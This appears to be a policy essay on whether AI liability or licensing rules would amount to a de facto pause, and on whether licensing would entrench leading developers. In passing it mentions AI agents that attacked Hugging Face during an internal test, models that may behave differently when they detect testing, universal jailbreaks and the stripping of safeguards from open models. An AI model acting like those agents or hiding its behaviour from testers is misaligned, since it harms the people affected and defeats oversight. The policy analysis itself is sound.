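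An audit might not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5 either. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic was following its published approach to jailbreaks, but officials would still have had to decide how to respond to Amazon's report. For such cases, Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it disclosed the restriction and a court could review it.

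Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under a government agency's supervision. Certified auditors would need similar support. If a company ignored a bad audit and no statute let a regulator act on it, the government would again have to rely on export controls or an informal request.

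## When liability or licensing would amount to a pause

The American restrictions of summer 2026 held up two companies' finished models for 13 and 18 days, and training went on throughout. Hardly anyone in the pause movement would call that a pause. But a rule that does not order a halt can still cause one, and many campaigners hope that strict liability or a statutory licence would do so. Four questions help to decide whether a rule has had this effect:

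- What stops: training, use inside the company, or only release?
- Which developers have to stop?
- How long does the stop last?
- What would end it?

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would order a halt to all work that advances general AI capabilities, under a coalition led by the United States and China. People would keep the applications they already have. The halt would last until development could proceed safely, which MIRI thinks might take decades.

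To count as a de facto pause, a liability or licensing rule should at least stop every frontier developer it covers from training or releasing more capable models, and do so for longer than the few months that usually separate one model from the next. If a developer can end the stop by paying a fee or waiting for a known date, the rule has caused a delay rather than a pause.

Blocking releases is much weaker than blocking training, because a company can keep improving models it does not sell. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The last of them scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a government had blocked every release since August, the public would have seen a pause while Anthropic's researchers kept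 developing models.

### The break-even risk under liability

Liability stops a project only if the company expects to lose money on it. Let V be what the project is worth to the company after ordinary costs. The company goes ahead if V is greater than the p × min(H, W) that it expects to pay, where p is again the chance of a disaster, H the harm and W the most it can pay. The highest risk it will accept is therefore:

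p = V / min(H, W)

Suppose the project is worth $20 billion to the company, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the company can pay at most $500 billion. It will go ahead if it puts the chance of disaster below 20/500, or 4%. If it had to pay for all the harm, the limit would be 20/10,000, or 0.2%. At a risk of 3%, the company expects to pay $15 billion and gain $5 billion overall, while the expected harm is $300 billion.

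Few developers would admit to a 4% chance that their next model will kill a million people, so liability limited to what they can pay would probably stop none of them. A threshold of 0.2% is stricter, and some developers might struggle to convince themselves that their risk was below it. Weil proposes punitive damages, and Trout a state fee, to lower the threshold from 4% towards 0.2%.

Even when liability changes a company's decision, it may only delay the release. Suppose the company puts the risk at 5%, and six months of safety work costing $6 billion would reduce it to 2%. On average, releasing the model immediately would lose $5 billion and doing the work first would earn $4 billion, so the company would do the work and then release. Weil told AXRP that he wants developers to respond this way, for example by waiting six months for better safety tools if they think a release carries a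 one in a million chance of human extinction. But if the company had to bear the whole $10 trillion, even a 2% risk would be far too high, and it would shelve the project until it found a way to reduce the risk further.

The ARCH Act does not meet the test for a de facto pause. It leaves the 4% limit in place for the company in this example, and a developer that accepts the risk can keep training and releasing models. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute does not claim that the bill would amount to a pause. It says that liability would encourage developers to make models safe before release.

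Weil would go further than the ARCH Act but doesn't want a pause either. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) responds to the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation, arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. If a system can be expected to do more good than harm, building it should still be profitable. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that developers would have strong incentives to invest even after paying for the risks.

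But full liability could halt projects that were worth doing, unless the government added the subsidies that Weil also supports, because a company collects only part of the good that its model does. Suppose the $20 billion project would also bring its users $180 billion in benefits they don't pay for. Society would break even at a 2% risk, but a company that had to bear the full harm would stop at 0.2%. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 10% need not worry about this difference, since the project would fail either test.

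#### What the calculation leaves out

The company decides whether to proceed based on its own estimate of p. If the real risk is 5% but the managers believe it is 0.1%, they expect to pay $10 billion even under full liability, and they go ahead. With several companies in the market, the one with the most optimistic managers is the least likely to stop.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to counter such optimism, and on AXRP he suggested combining it with licensing. The regulator would decide how much insurance a model needed rather than approve or refuse the model itself, and the developer could deploy it after finding an affordable policy. This could accidentally create a de facto pause. If the regulator required $100 billion of cover and insurers could offer only $20 billion, nobody could release a model, however safe. The pause would end when insurers found more capital, which has little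 to do with whether the models had become safer.

A company facing competition will accept more risk. If giving up the project would also cost it $80 billion in business lost to a rival, going ahead is worth $100 billion, and the limit rises from 4% to 20%. The rival might be in another country. Weil accepts that strong liability in one country could push development to places without it, and that victims would struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in their country. He suggests treaties under which each country's courts would enforce the other's judgments. These would help against a private company, but much less against a government laboratory. Governments can often exempt themselves from liability, and Weil thinks officials respond more to politics than to the threat of damages.

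The calculation also treats the company as one person who cares only about money. Some founders would build a more capable model at a loss because they think it is historically important, or because they trust themselves with it more than they trust their competitors. Others might stop well below 4% because they don't want to kill anyone. A fall in the share price after a smaller accident could matter more to a board than a court judgment that might come ten years later.

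### Aguirre's plan to stop AGI

Unlike Weil, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants liability to keep developers from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. His March 2025 plan to prevent AGI, *Keep the Future Human*, sets out the legal measures in *How to not build AGI*. Developers of AGI would face strict, joint and several liability, and Aguirre expects most of them "to simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it trustworthy and controllable.

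The plan works by making it cheaper to develop AI that does not combine high capability, generality and autonomy. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a *safe harbour* if its system was weak, narrow, passive or small, or if the developer could show that the system was safe and controllable. A self-driving car would qualify because it is narrow, even though it is autonomous. A capable and general model would also qualify if it could do little without a person directing it. Companies could still make money from such systems, and the plan relies on them preferring to do so.

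Weil and Aguirre both propose strict liability, but for different purposes. Weil would set the payment equal to the expected harm and let developers decide whether to proceed. Aguirre wants the payment to be high enough to deter them from building AGI. But he writes that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public, and treats it as a measure legislators can enact quickly while they set up a regulator. He would also let judges halt training or operation that endangers the public, under conditions written into the law, whereas the ARCH Act contains no such conditions.

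He expects companies to stop because their own leaders would be at risk. But Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* make executives and directors personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. A board that built AGI carefully would be risking only the company's money. The break-even limit for the company in the example would then be 4% again, and the halt would depend on the injunctions and the licences.

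#### Five tiers and two caps

Aguirre's example of a licensing system sorts models by how many of the three properties they have:

| Risk tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
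| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | As above, with guarantees of controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban in the last row is an ordered pause, and only an international agreement to raise the caps would end it. A de facto pause could occur in the row above it. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality and OpenAI's o3 as an example of strong intelligence. Autonomy was still missing in early 2025, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it. The leading agents of 2026 almost certainly belong in RT-3.

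If so, their developers could not meet the conditions for deployment. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually, so it could not have guaranteed resistance to misuse, and no developer can promise a permanent kill switch for weights it has published. The plan would therefore withdraw products already on sale, or keep their successors off the market, until safety research produced guarantees that nobody can give today. As far as release is concerned, the plan easily meets the test for a de facto pause.

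It is unclear whether training would stop as well. The table in the appendices requires only an approved plan before training a model in RT-3, so companies could keep training AGI and using it internally if their plans were approved. In the main text, the top of the licensing system requires quantitative guarantees of safety and control *before development*, which would force companies to stop. The main text's version makes more sense for a proposal meant to prevent AGI from existing.

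#### How much the compute cap would stop

When Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27 FLOP, no one had trained a model with that much compute, and that may still be true. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have also found ways to train models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

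This creates a problem for the liability half of the plan. One safe harbour covers models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the cap, so 10^26 at most. To qualify, a developer would only have to supply credible estimates of the model's training compute and operating speed. Many of the Claude models of 2026 might escape strict liability, however autonomous and capable they were, if their operating speed also stayed below its threshold.

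Aguirre's method of counting would catch some of them because it includes the computation behind any model that supplied training data. If a developer spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP training a model on data written by another model that took 2 × 10^26, the total is at least 2.3 × 10^26, which is too high for the safe harbour. The method also makes the cap tighter over time. If each new model took 10^26 FLOP and learned from data written by the one before, the tenth model's total would reach 10^27. But the count restarts where a person has significantly changed the data, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that their staff had done so.

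Better algorithms make the cap less restrictive, as they do any fixed threshold, and Aguirre accepts that regulators would have to lower it or eventually rely on direct tests of capability.

### What decides whether a licence stops development

Under a licensing law, an optimistic developer has to persuade a regulator. Two laws that both require "approval before training" could have opposite effects, depending on what happens when the regulator doesn't answer an application. An overworked regulator would let models through unexamined if no answer counts as approval, but would unintentionally halt development if it counts as refusal.

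American drug law uses both rules. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. To sell the drug, it must wait for approval, even if the agency misses its target date. The first rule suits an early, limited step that officials can interrupt, and the second suits a release they could not easily reverse. For AI, the approval requirement might need to come first, because a dangerous model can escape or do harm during training.

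Aguirre would build the second rule into the hardware. Chips would stop after performing the fixed amount of computation their licence allowed, so a regulator could shut down a model by not renewing the licence. This is hard to evade, but a strike or a failed server at the regulator's office could also shut down a model that no one had found dangerous.

ControlAI's briefs set no deadline and leave this choice open. A deadline would settle it only if the law also specified what happens when the date passes. The Sanders and Casar bill orders a pause until a new agency has a review process, so the length of the pause would depend partly on how quickly the agency could hire.

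#### Staffing

Epoch AI estimates from current trends that developers will have trained around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, or about 57 new models a year. If each one needed a licence and a team of ten reviewers took two months over an application, an office with 50 reviewers could decide 30 applications a year. By the start of 2030 it would have a backlog of about 80, nearly three years' work, whereas an office with 95 reviewers would keep up.

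If the regulator's silence counted as refusal, a competent applicant would wait two months or three years, depending on whether the regulator could pay 45 people. An opponent of AI could then cause a pause by cutting the regulator's budget, and an opponent of regulation could do the same by accident. ControlAI suggests funding the American regulator through fees on the companies, as the FDA is in part, which would reduce this risk. It also wants a panel of commissioners to lead the regulator, but vacancies can stop such a panel from making decisions. The federal commission that approves gas pipelines had too few members to decide major cases from February to August 2017, and the projects waited.

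#### The standard of proof

A developer can usually show that it followed a list of procedures, but showing that a model is safe is much harder, and ordinary testing is impractical for ruling out rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million independent trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for uses that resemble the trials, and a model that detected that it was being tested might behave differently outside the test.

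Better access for outsiders would help, but perhaps not enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Staff at both organizations were still very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence, and Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence from the published version. If a licence had required proof that this acceleration was below some limit, an honest regulator would have had trouble granting it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose standard safety documentation because present secrecy makes safety claims hard to verify. Such records would make a moderate standard workable, but they could not guarantee safety when the evidence itself is uncertain.

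Some developers have considered stopping at a limit voluntarily. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would promise not to cross a shared limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. The limit would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this measure leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could stay within a limit based on loss alone and still make its models much more capable. But the milestone is a useful idea for a licensing law, because developers would know what would end the stop.

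#### Today's models under ControlAI's prohibitions

ControlAI's prohibitions apply no matter what an applicant can prove about its procedures, so they could stop development even if the licensing office were fast and well staffed. Read literally, they would probably require the regulator to reject the leading agents of 2026, which depend on access to outside systems and would have needed a safety case before training.

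The ban on AI that improves AI would cover work already being done in the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. ControlAI's wording has no exception for supervised work. But Anthropic was already training frontier models in February, when people led nearly all of this work, so a ban on AI-led research would probably slow development a good deal without halting it, unless the regulator also counted a model that writes code or training data as improving another model.

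Narrower versions would stop less. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement *without human oversight*, which would still allow Anthropic's supervised research. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a deal with China that would set a speed limit on AI-run research and let the two countries pause development together if the risks were too high. The speed limit alone would not meet the test for a pause, because it is designed to let research continue at a slower pace.

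ControlAI probably does not intend to remove current products, because it promises in its brief to preserve the benefits of practical AI. Its plan to automatically approve applications that add no significant capability, combined with strict prohibitions, would keep existing products available and hold back more capable ones. This is very close to MIRI's proposal, and it would fully meet the test if the regulator applied the prohibitions to training.

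### Reactors, drugs and dynamite

Nuclear power is the example people most often give of a licensing system that stopped an industry. The United States approved the construction of no new power reactors between 1978 and February 2012, but utilities had lost interest before the approvals stopped. None of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978 was finished, largely because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and construction costs rose. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then led to stricter rules, which added to the cost.

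Events after 2012 also suggest the licence was only part of the problem. By 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed 14 new large reactors, and companies have completed two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle's owners applied in 2008, got their licence in just under four years, and spent more than $30 billion on a project they had expected to cost about $14 billion. France also licenses reactors, and brought more than 50 into operation between 1977 and 2000.

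The commission does refuse applicants who have not proved their case. In January 2022 it rejected an application the start-up Oklo had filed almost two years earlier, because the company had not supplied enough information about accidents and safety systems. Oklo was free to apply again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so a government can demand faster approvals.

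Nuclear power kept growing during the gap in new approvals. Companies finished many reactors that already had permits, and American nuclear output roughly tripled between 1980 and 2010. An AI licence that applied only to new training runs could similarly let companies increase sales of the models they had already built. Pause campaigners might accept that more readily than opponents of nuclear power did, since their main concern is more capable models.

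Drug approval better shows what a demanding licence does when the regulator has staff and an accepted method of proof. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and those that succeed often take ten years. Yet the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, and its target for an ordinary application is about a year. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers.

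The FDA can demand proof without stopping the drug industry because companies can supply it through controlled trials. AI developers have no comparable method for catastrophic risk, and until they do, the same burden of proof would produce far more refusals. A year's review is also tolerable for a drug that will sell for a decade, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. A model that spent a year in review would be several generations old when customers got it, and the developer could have trained its successors in the meantime.

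Strict liability has not stopped blasting, where companies can pay for the harm they cause. In 1849 a New York court held a canal company liable for debris that its blasting threw onto a neighbour's land, whether or not the company had been careful. American mines, quarries and builders still use well over a million tonnes of explosives a year. If a blast is worth $20,000 to a quarry and might do $200,000 of damage to a house, blasting is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 10%, and the real chance is usually much smaller. The quarry can also use smaller charges or buy insurance. This is good evidence for Weil's claim that strict liability lets useful activities continue, but it is little evidence about a $10 trillion disaster, which no quarry can cause.

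Vaccines offer a closer case for uninsurable harm. In 1976 the American government planned to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not sell the vaccine without cover. For a few weeks liability had produced something like a pause. Congress ended it in August by making the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn.

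Congress had done much the same for nuclear power in 1957, when it capped reactor owners' liability. In both cases the government badly wanted what the industry offered, and it took over the liability instead of letting the work stop. Pause campaigners who hope liability will halt frontier AI should expect developers to ask for the same treatment as soon as liability starts to slow them. A legislature that wanted the halt to last would have to order it or give a regulator the power to refuse licenses.

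## Would licensing protect the leading companies?

A licence that doesn't stop any of the leading companies can still keep newcomers out. Since 2023, critics have argued that licensing AI would lead to *entrenchment*, because newcomers would find the rules harder to meet than the leaders would, which would shield the leaders from competition. Many critics also accuse the leaders of wanting this, and call it *regulatory capture*, meaning an industry's control over the rules or officials that should restrain it. The two claims need different evidence, because a company can profit from a licence that it asked for in good faith.

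### Four ways a licence could keep rivals out

Much of the cost of a licence does not depend on the applicant's size. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million if H100 chips cost $2 an hour each and run at 40% of their full speed. If a licence application cost $10 million in testing, security work and lawyers, it would add about 70% to the training costs of a small developer that makes one such run. It would add 0.2% to the training costs of a large developer that spends $5 billion a year on training, or 2% if that developer applied ten times a year.

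The choice of threshold limits how bad this can get, because the hardest-hit applicant is the one just above it:

| A licence is required above | Spending of the smallest applicant | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | About 70% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | About 7% |
| $1 billion a year on AI research | $1 billion | 1% |

The first two rows leave out the cost of staff and failed experiments, so the real shares would be lower. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved, the 10^26 run would cost about $70 million and the share would double to 14%. Ball (2025) similarly argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A threshold based on spending mostly avoids this problem.

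The leading developers would also influence the standards, because officials have to learn from someone what a good safety case looks like, and those companies employ many of the people who know. Even if everyone acted in good faith, a standard based on the companies' own practices might require a large security department, or monitoring that only makes sense if the developer runs the model on its own servers.

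Delay is a third problem for newcomers. A start-up with $100 million that spends $10 million a month would use a fifth of its money during a 60-day review, while a leading company could keep selling its previous model. Few start-ups could keep technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions, as OpenAI did while the government tested GPT-5.6.

Licensing could stop even well-funded developers from releasing open-weight models. A licence that required developers to monitor a model's use or shut it down, as the Center for AI Policy's bill did, would in effect ban open weights above the threshold, because developers can't reliably do either once people have downloaded the model. Ball, who would encourage monitoring, notes that people can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, often with little computation. In 2025 he still thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier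 probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

### The critics' arguments from 2023 to 2026

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), is the best-known early case against licensing. They argued that governments could not enforce it. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, took 384 chips 60 days, which they estimated cost under $1 million. Enforcement would require more and more surveillance as training costs fell, and would gain a few years at most. They also argued that licensing would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. If thousands of applications depend on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software may find that every other employer uses the same software.

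The two arguments are hard to combine, because licensed companies gain little protection if anyone can train a powerful model without a licence. Both can be true if the rule stops law-abiding competitors but not criminals or foreign laboratories. That is plausible, but the resulting monopoly would be weaker than the one critics usually warn of. The Falcon example is also a better guide to the cost of catching up with an old model than to the cost of building a new one, since a single training run of 10^26 FLOP now costs over a hundred times as much.

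Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, was more worried about power than prices. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper on frontier regulation, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that the public would get a restricted chatbot while a few companies kept the full model and used it to build the next one faster. He also warned that a licensing board with the final say over who could compete might become the most powerful group in the world, which would make it an obvious target for capture.

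Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development, because he thinks a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this view, because the models did their damage during a test inside OpenAI, before release. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but a law covering internal tests would have to regulate what developers do in their own laboratories, which would remove much of the difference between regulating use and regulating development.

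Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source software. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the question too. LeCun made a similar accusation against Anthropic in November 2025, after the company reported that state-backed hackers had used Claude.

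The argument has since spread beyond computer scientists. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect or change. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. It proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete. The commons would address concentration directly, but it would also need a licence.

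David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has been the most politically important critic. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks predicts an AI agency would create long queues for testing and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. That is a fair answer to the claim that any regulation kills competition, but restaurants are cheap to open, and cities don't make new ones wait while inspectors decide whether that type of kitchen can be safe at all.

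### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, many of the best of which come from China. Nvidia organised an open letter defending them on the grounds that open weights create competition among model developers and cloud, chip and software companies, and that customers who can run a model themselves are less dependent on one supplier. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after people noticed their absence, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

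Part of the dispute concerned distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on foreign companies that distilled American models, and officials suspected that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had been distilled from Fable 5. Masnick doubts this because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. Anthropic had already complained to a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it.

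In his title, Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes open models good. Amodei told critics in August that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and address their particular risks. The two descriptions may be closer than they sound, because a leading company has no better model to distil from. A rule against distillation would therefore mostly constrain the companies behind it, even if lawmakers adopted the rule for good reasons.

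All the participants had commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who trains or runs an open model. But two of the three leading companies eventually defended open weights in public, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the leaders share one plan to eliminate them.

### Who called the slowdown a cartel

Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman quickly promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

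In his reply, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named. The suspicion is not confined to one party. In the liberal *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) also dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed that everyone slow down.

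The economic worry is sound. Suppose four leading companies each spend $5 billion a year on training and agree to halve that spending. Each saves $2.5 billion, and none loses customers to the other three. They would benefit even if they had agreed purely for safety. The arrangement would last only as long as no outsider caught up, so the four would have a reason to want a licence that restrains outsiders too.

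American law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output with great suspicion, and a safety motive may not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Sacks told the companies that they could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to build it, but a joint promise of that kind would raise antitrust concerns. A company could stop without that legal risk only by making the decision on its own.

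A licence required by statute avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey an act of Congress are not conspiring, and they may lawfully lobby for an act that hurts their rivals. But if the leading companies write the licence conditions, licensing can still protect them from competition.

### What the companies have asked for

*Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Altman telling a Senate committee on 16 May 2023 that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". His proposed agency could also revoke licences. Brookings notes that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, soon said something similar. Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects, and OpenAI repeated that month that models below a high threshold should need no licence. Critics who cite the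 testimony as proof of regulatory capture usually leave out these caveats.

OpenAI was less welcoming to rules that governments were about to pass. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and in 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047. By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position on licensing. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that he told senators it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, and that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz's main guess is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood.

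The mood changed again in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares what three chief executives proposed that summer:

- Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block a model's release from the start.
- Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, with voluntary reviews that could become compulsory.
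- Altman wants an international forum led by the United States that certifies countries and companies, and uses access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

Axios says the leading AI companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would have a much harder time. In September Altman called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

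The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June 2026 framework specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds or the assessors on which the rest of the framework would depend. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, yet the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress overrode state laws on frontier AI and let only a court block a model. Amodei (2026) later outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement while calling a pause infeasible and undesirable.

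This record is more consistent with companies accepting whatever regulation seems likely and seeking one national rule, on terms they find tolerable, than with a steady campaign for licences. A company that expected a licence to protect it would not have fought SB 1047, which covered only very large developers, or called an approval requirement disastrous two years after proposing it. The companies' approach may still entrench them, though more through influence over standards than through the licence itself.

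### What happened in other industries

The best-measured example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

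*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on small producers. It used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half.

These results do not transfer easily to AI licensing. The GDPR applied to tiny firms as well as large ones and required no advance approval, whereas most frontier proposals exempt everyone who cannot afford a very large training run. The websites' behaviour may be more relevant, since they seem to have kept the vendors they thought safest. A hospital choosing between AI suppliers might likewise prefer a famous licensed company to an unknown exempt one.

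Medicine is closer to AI licensing because companies need permission to sell. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that under American drug rules, research productivity fell very sharply at small firms and less at large ones. The large firms made up for the loss with extra sales because they had less competition. Small biotech companies now discover many new drugs, but they often sell them to a large company that can pay for the final trials. Small AI laboratories might end up in the same position.

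Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. In AI, the leaders would usually be the first to apply, and followers would benefit from what the regulator had learned. Stern also found that waits were shorter once the regulator had published objective guidelines, and that small firms were less likely to go first.

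The worst precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry from 1938 to 1978. Congress gave certificates to existing airlines, but new applicants had to show that the public needed their service. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to join the main scheduled industry and granted none. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the board as a warning against Amodei's plans. The commentator Erick Erickson says Anthropic's Claude wrote almost all of that column.

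But the FAA, not the board, licensed airlines for safety. It kept doing so after Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978, and new airlines quickly appeared. An AI regulator that judges only whether a model is safe would resemble the FAA, which Amodei takes as his template. One that scores applicants on reputation, as the Center for AI Policy proposed, would be more like the board. Large companies can influence the FAA too. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people.

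### Whether thresholds or a pause would prevent it

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in an August post, which Kahn says was prompted by criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies with low revenue or cheap models. Such exemptions answer the objection about fixed costs in principle, since an exempt company pays nothing. LawAI says that thresholds, like speed limits, are somewhat arbitrary at the margin but let governments keep rules proportionate, provided someone updates them.

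Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether exemptions for companies with less than $500 million in revenue would spare them. They have some reason to, because a start-up that builds on a licensed model may have to accept the licence's conditions in its contract, and its investors will ask what happens when it grows past the limit. The exemption protects small companies, but a company that grew enough to overtake the leaders would lose it.

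Supporters of licensing also reply that high costs have already limited frontier development to a few companies. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that larger and more expensive systems could let the few parties that can afford them capture all the economic value. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, would cost about $700 million at the rental price used above. A $10 million licence application would add less than 1.5% to that, so the fee would keep out almost nobody training at that scale.

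The leaders of a concentrated industry can still change. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it had carried out the largest known training run. OpenAI was clearly ahead in early 2023 and has since lost ground to Anthropic. A licensing office that took a year to approve new applicants could have slowed both xAI and Anthropic, even though both could easily have paid the fee.

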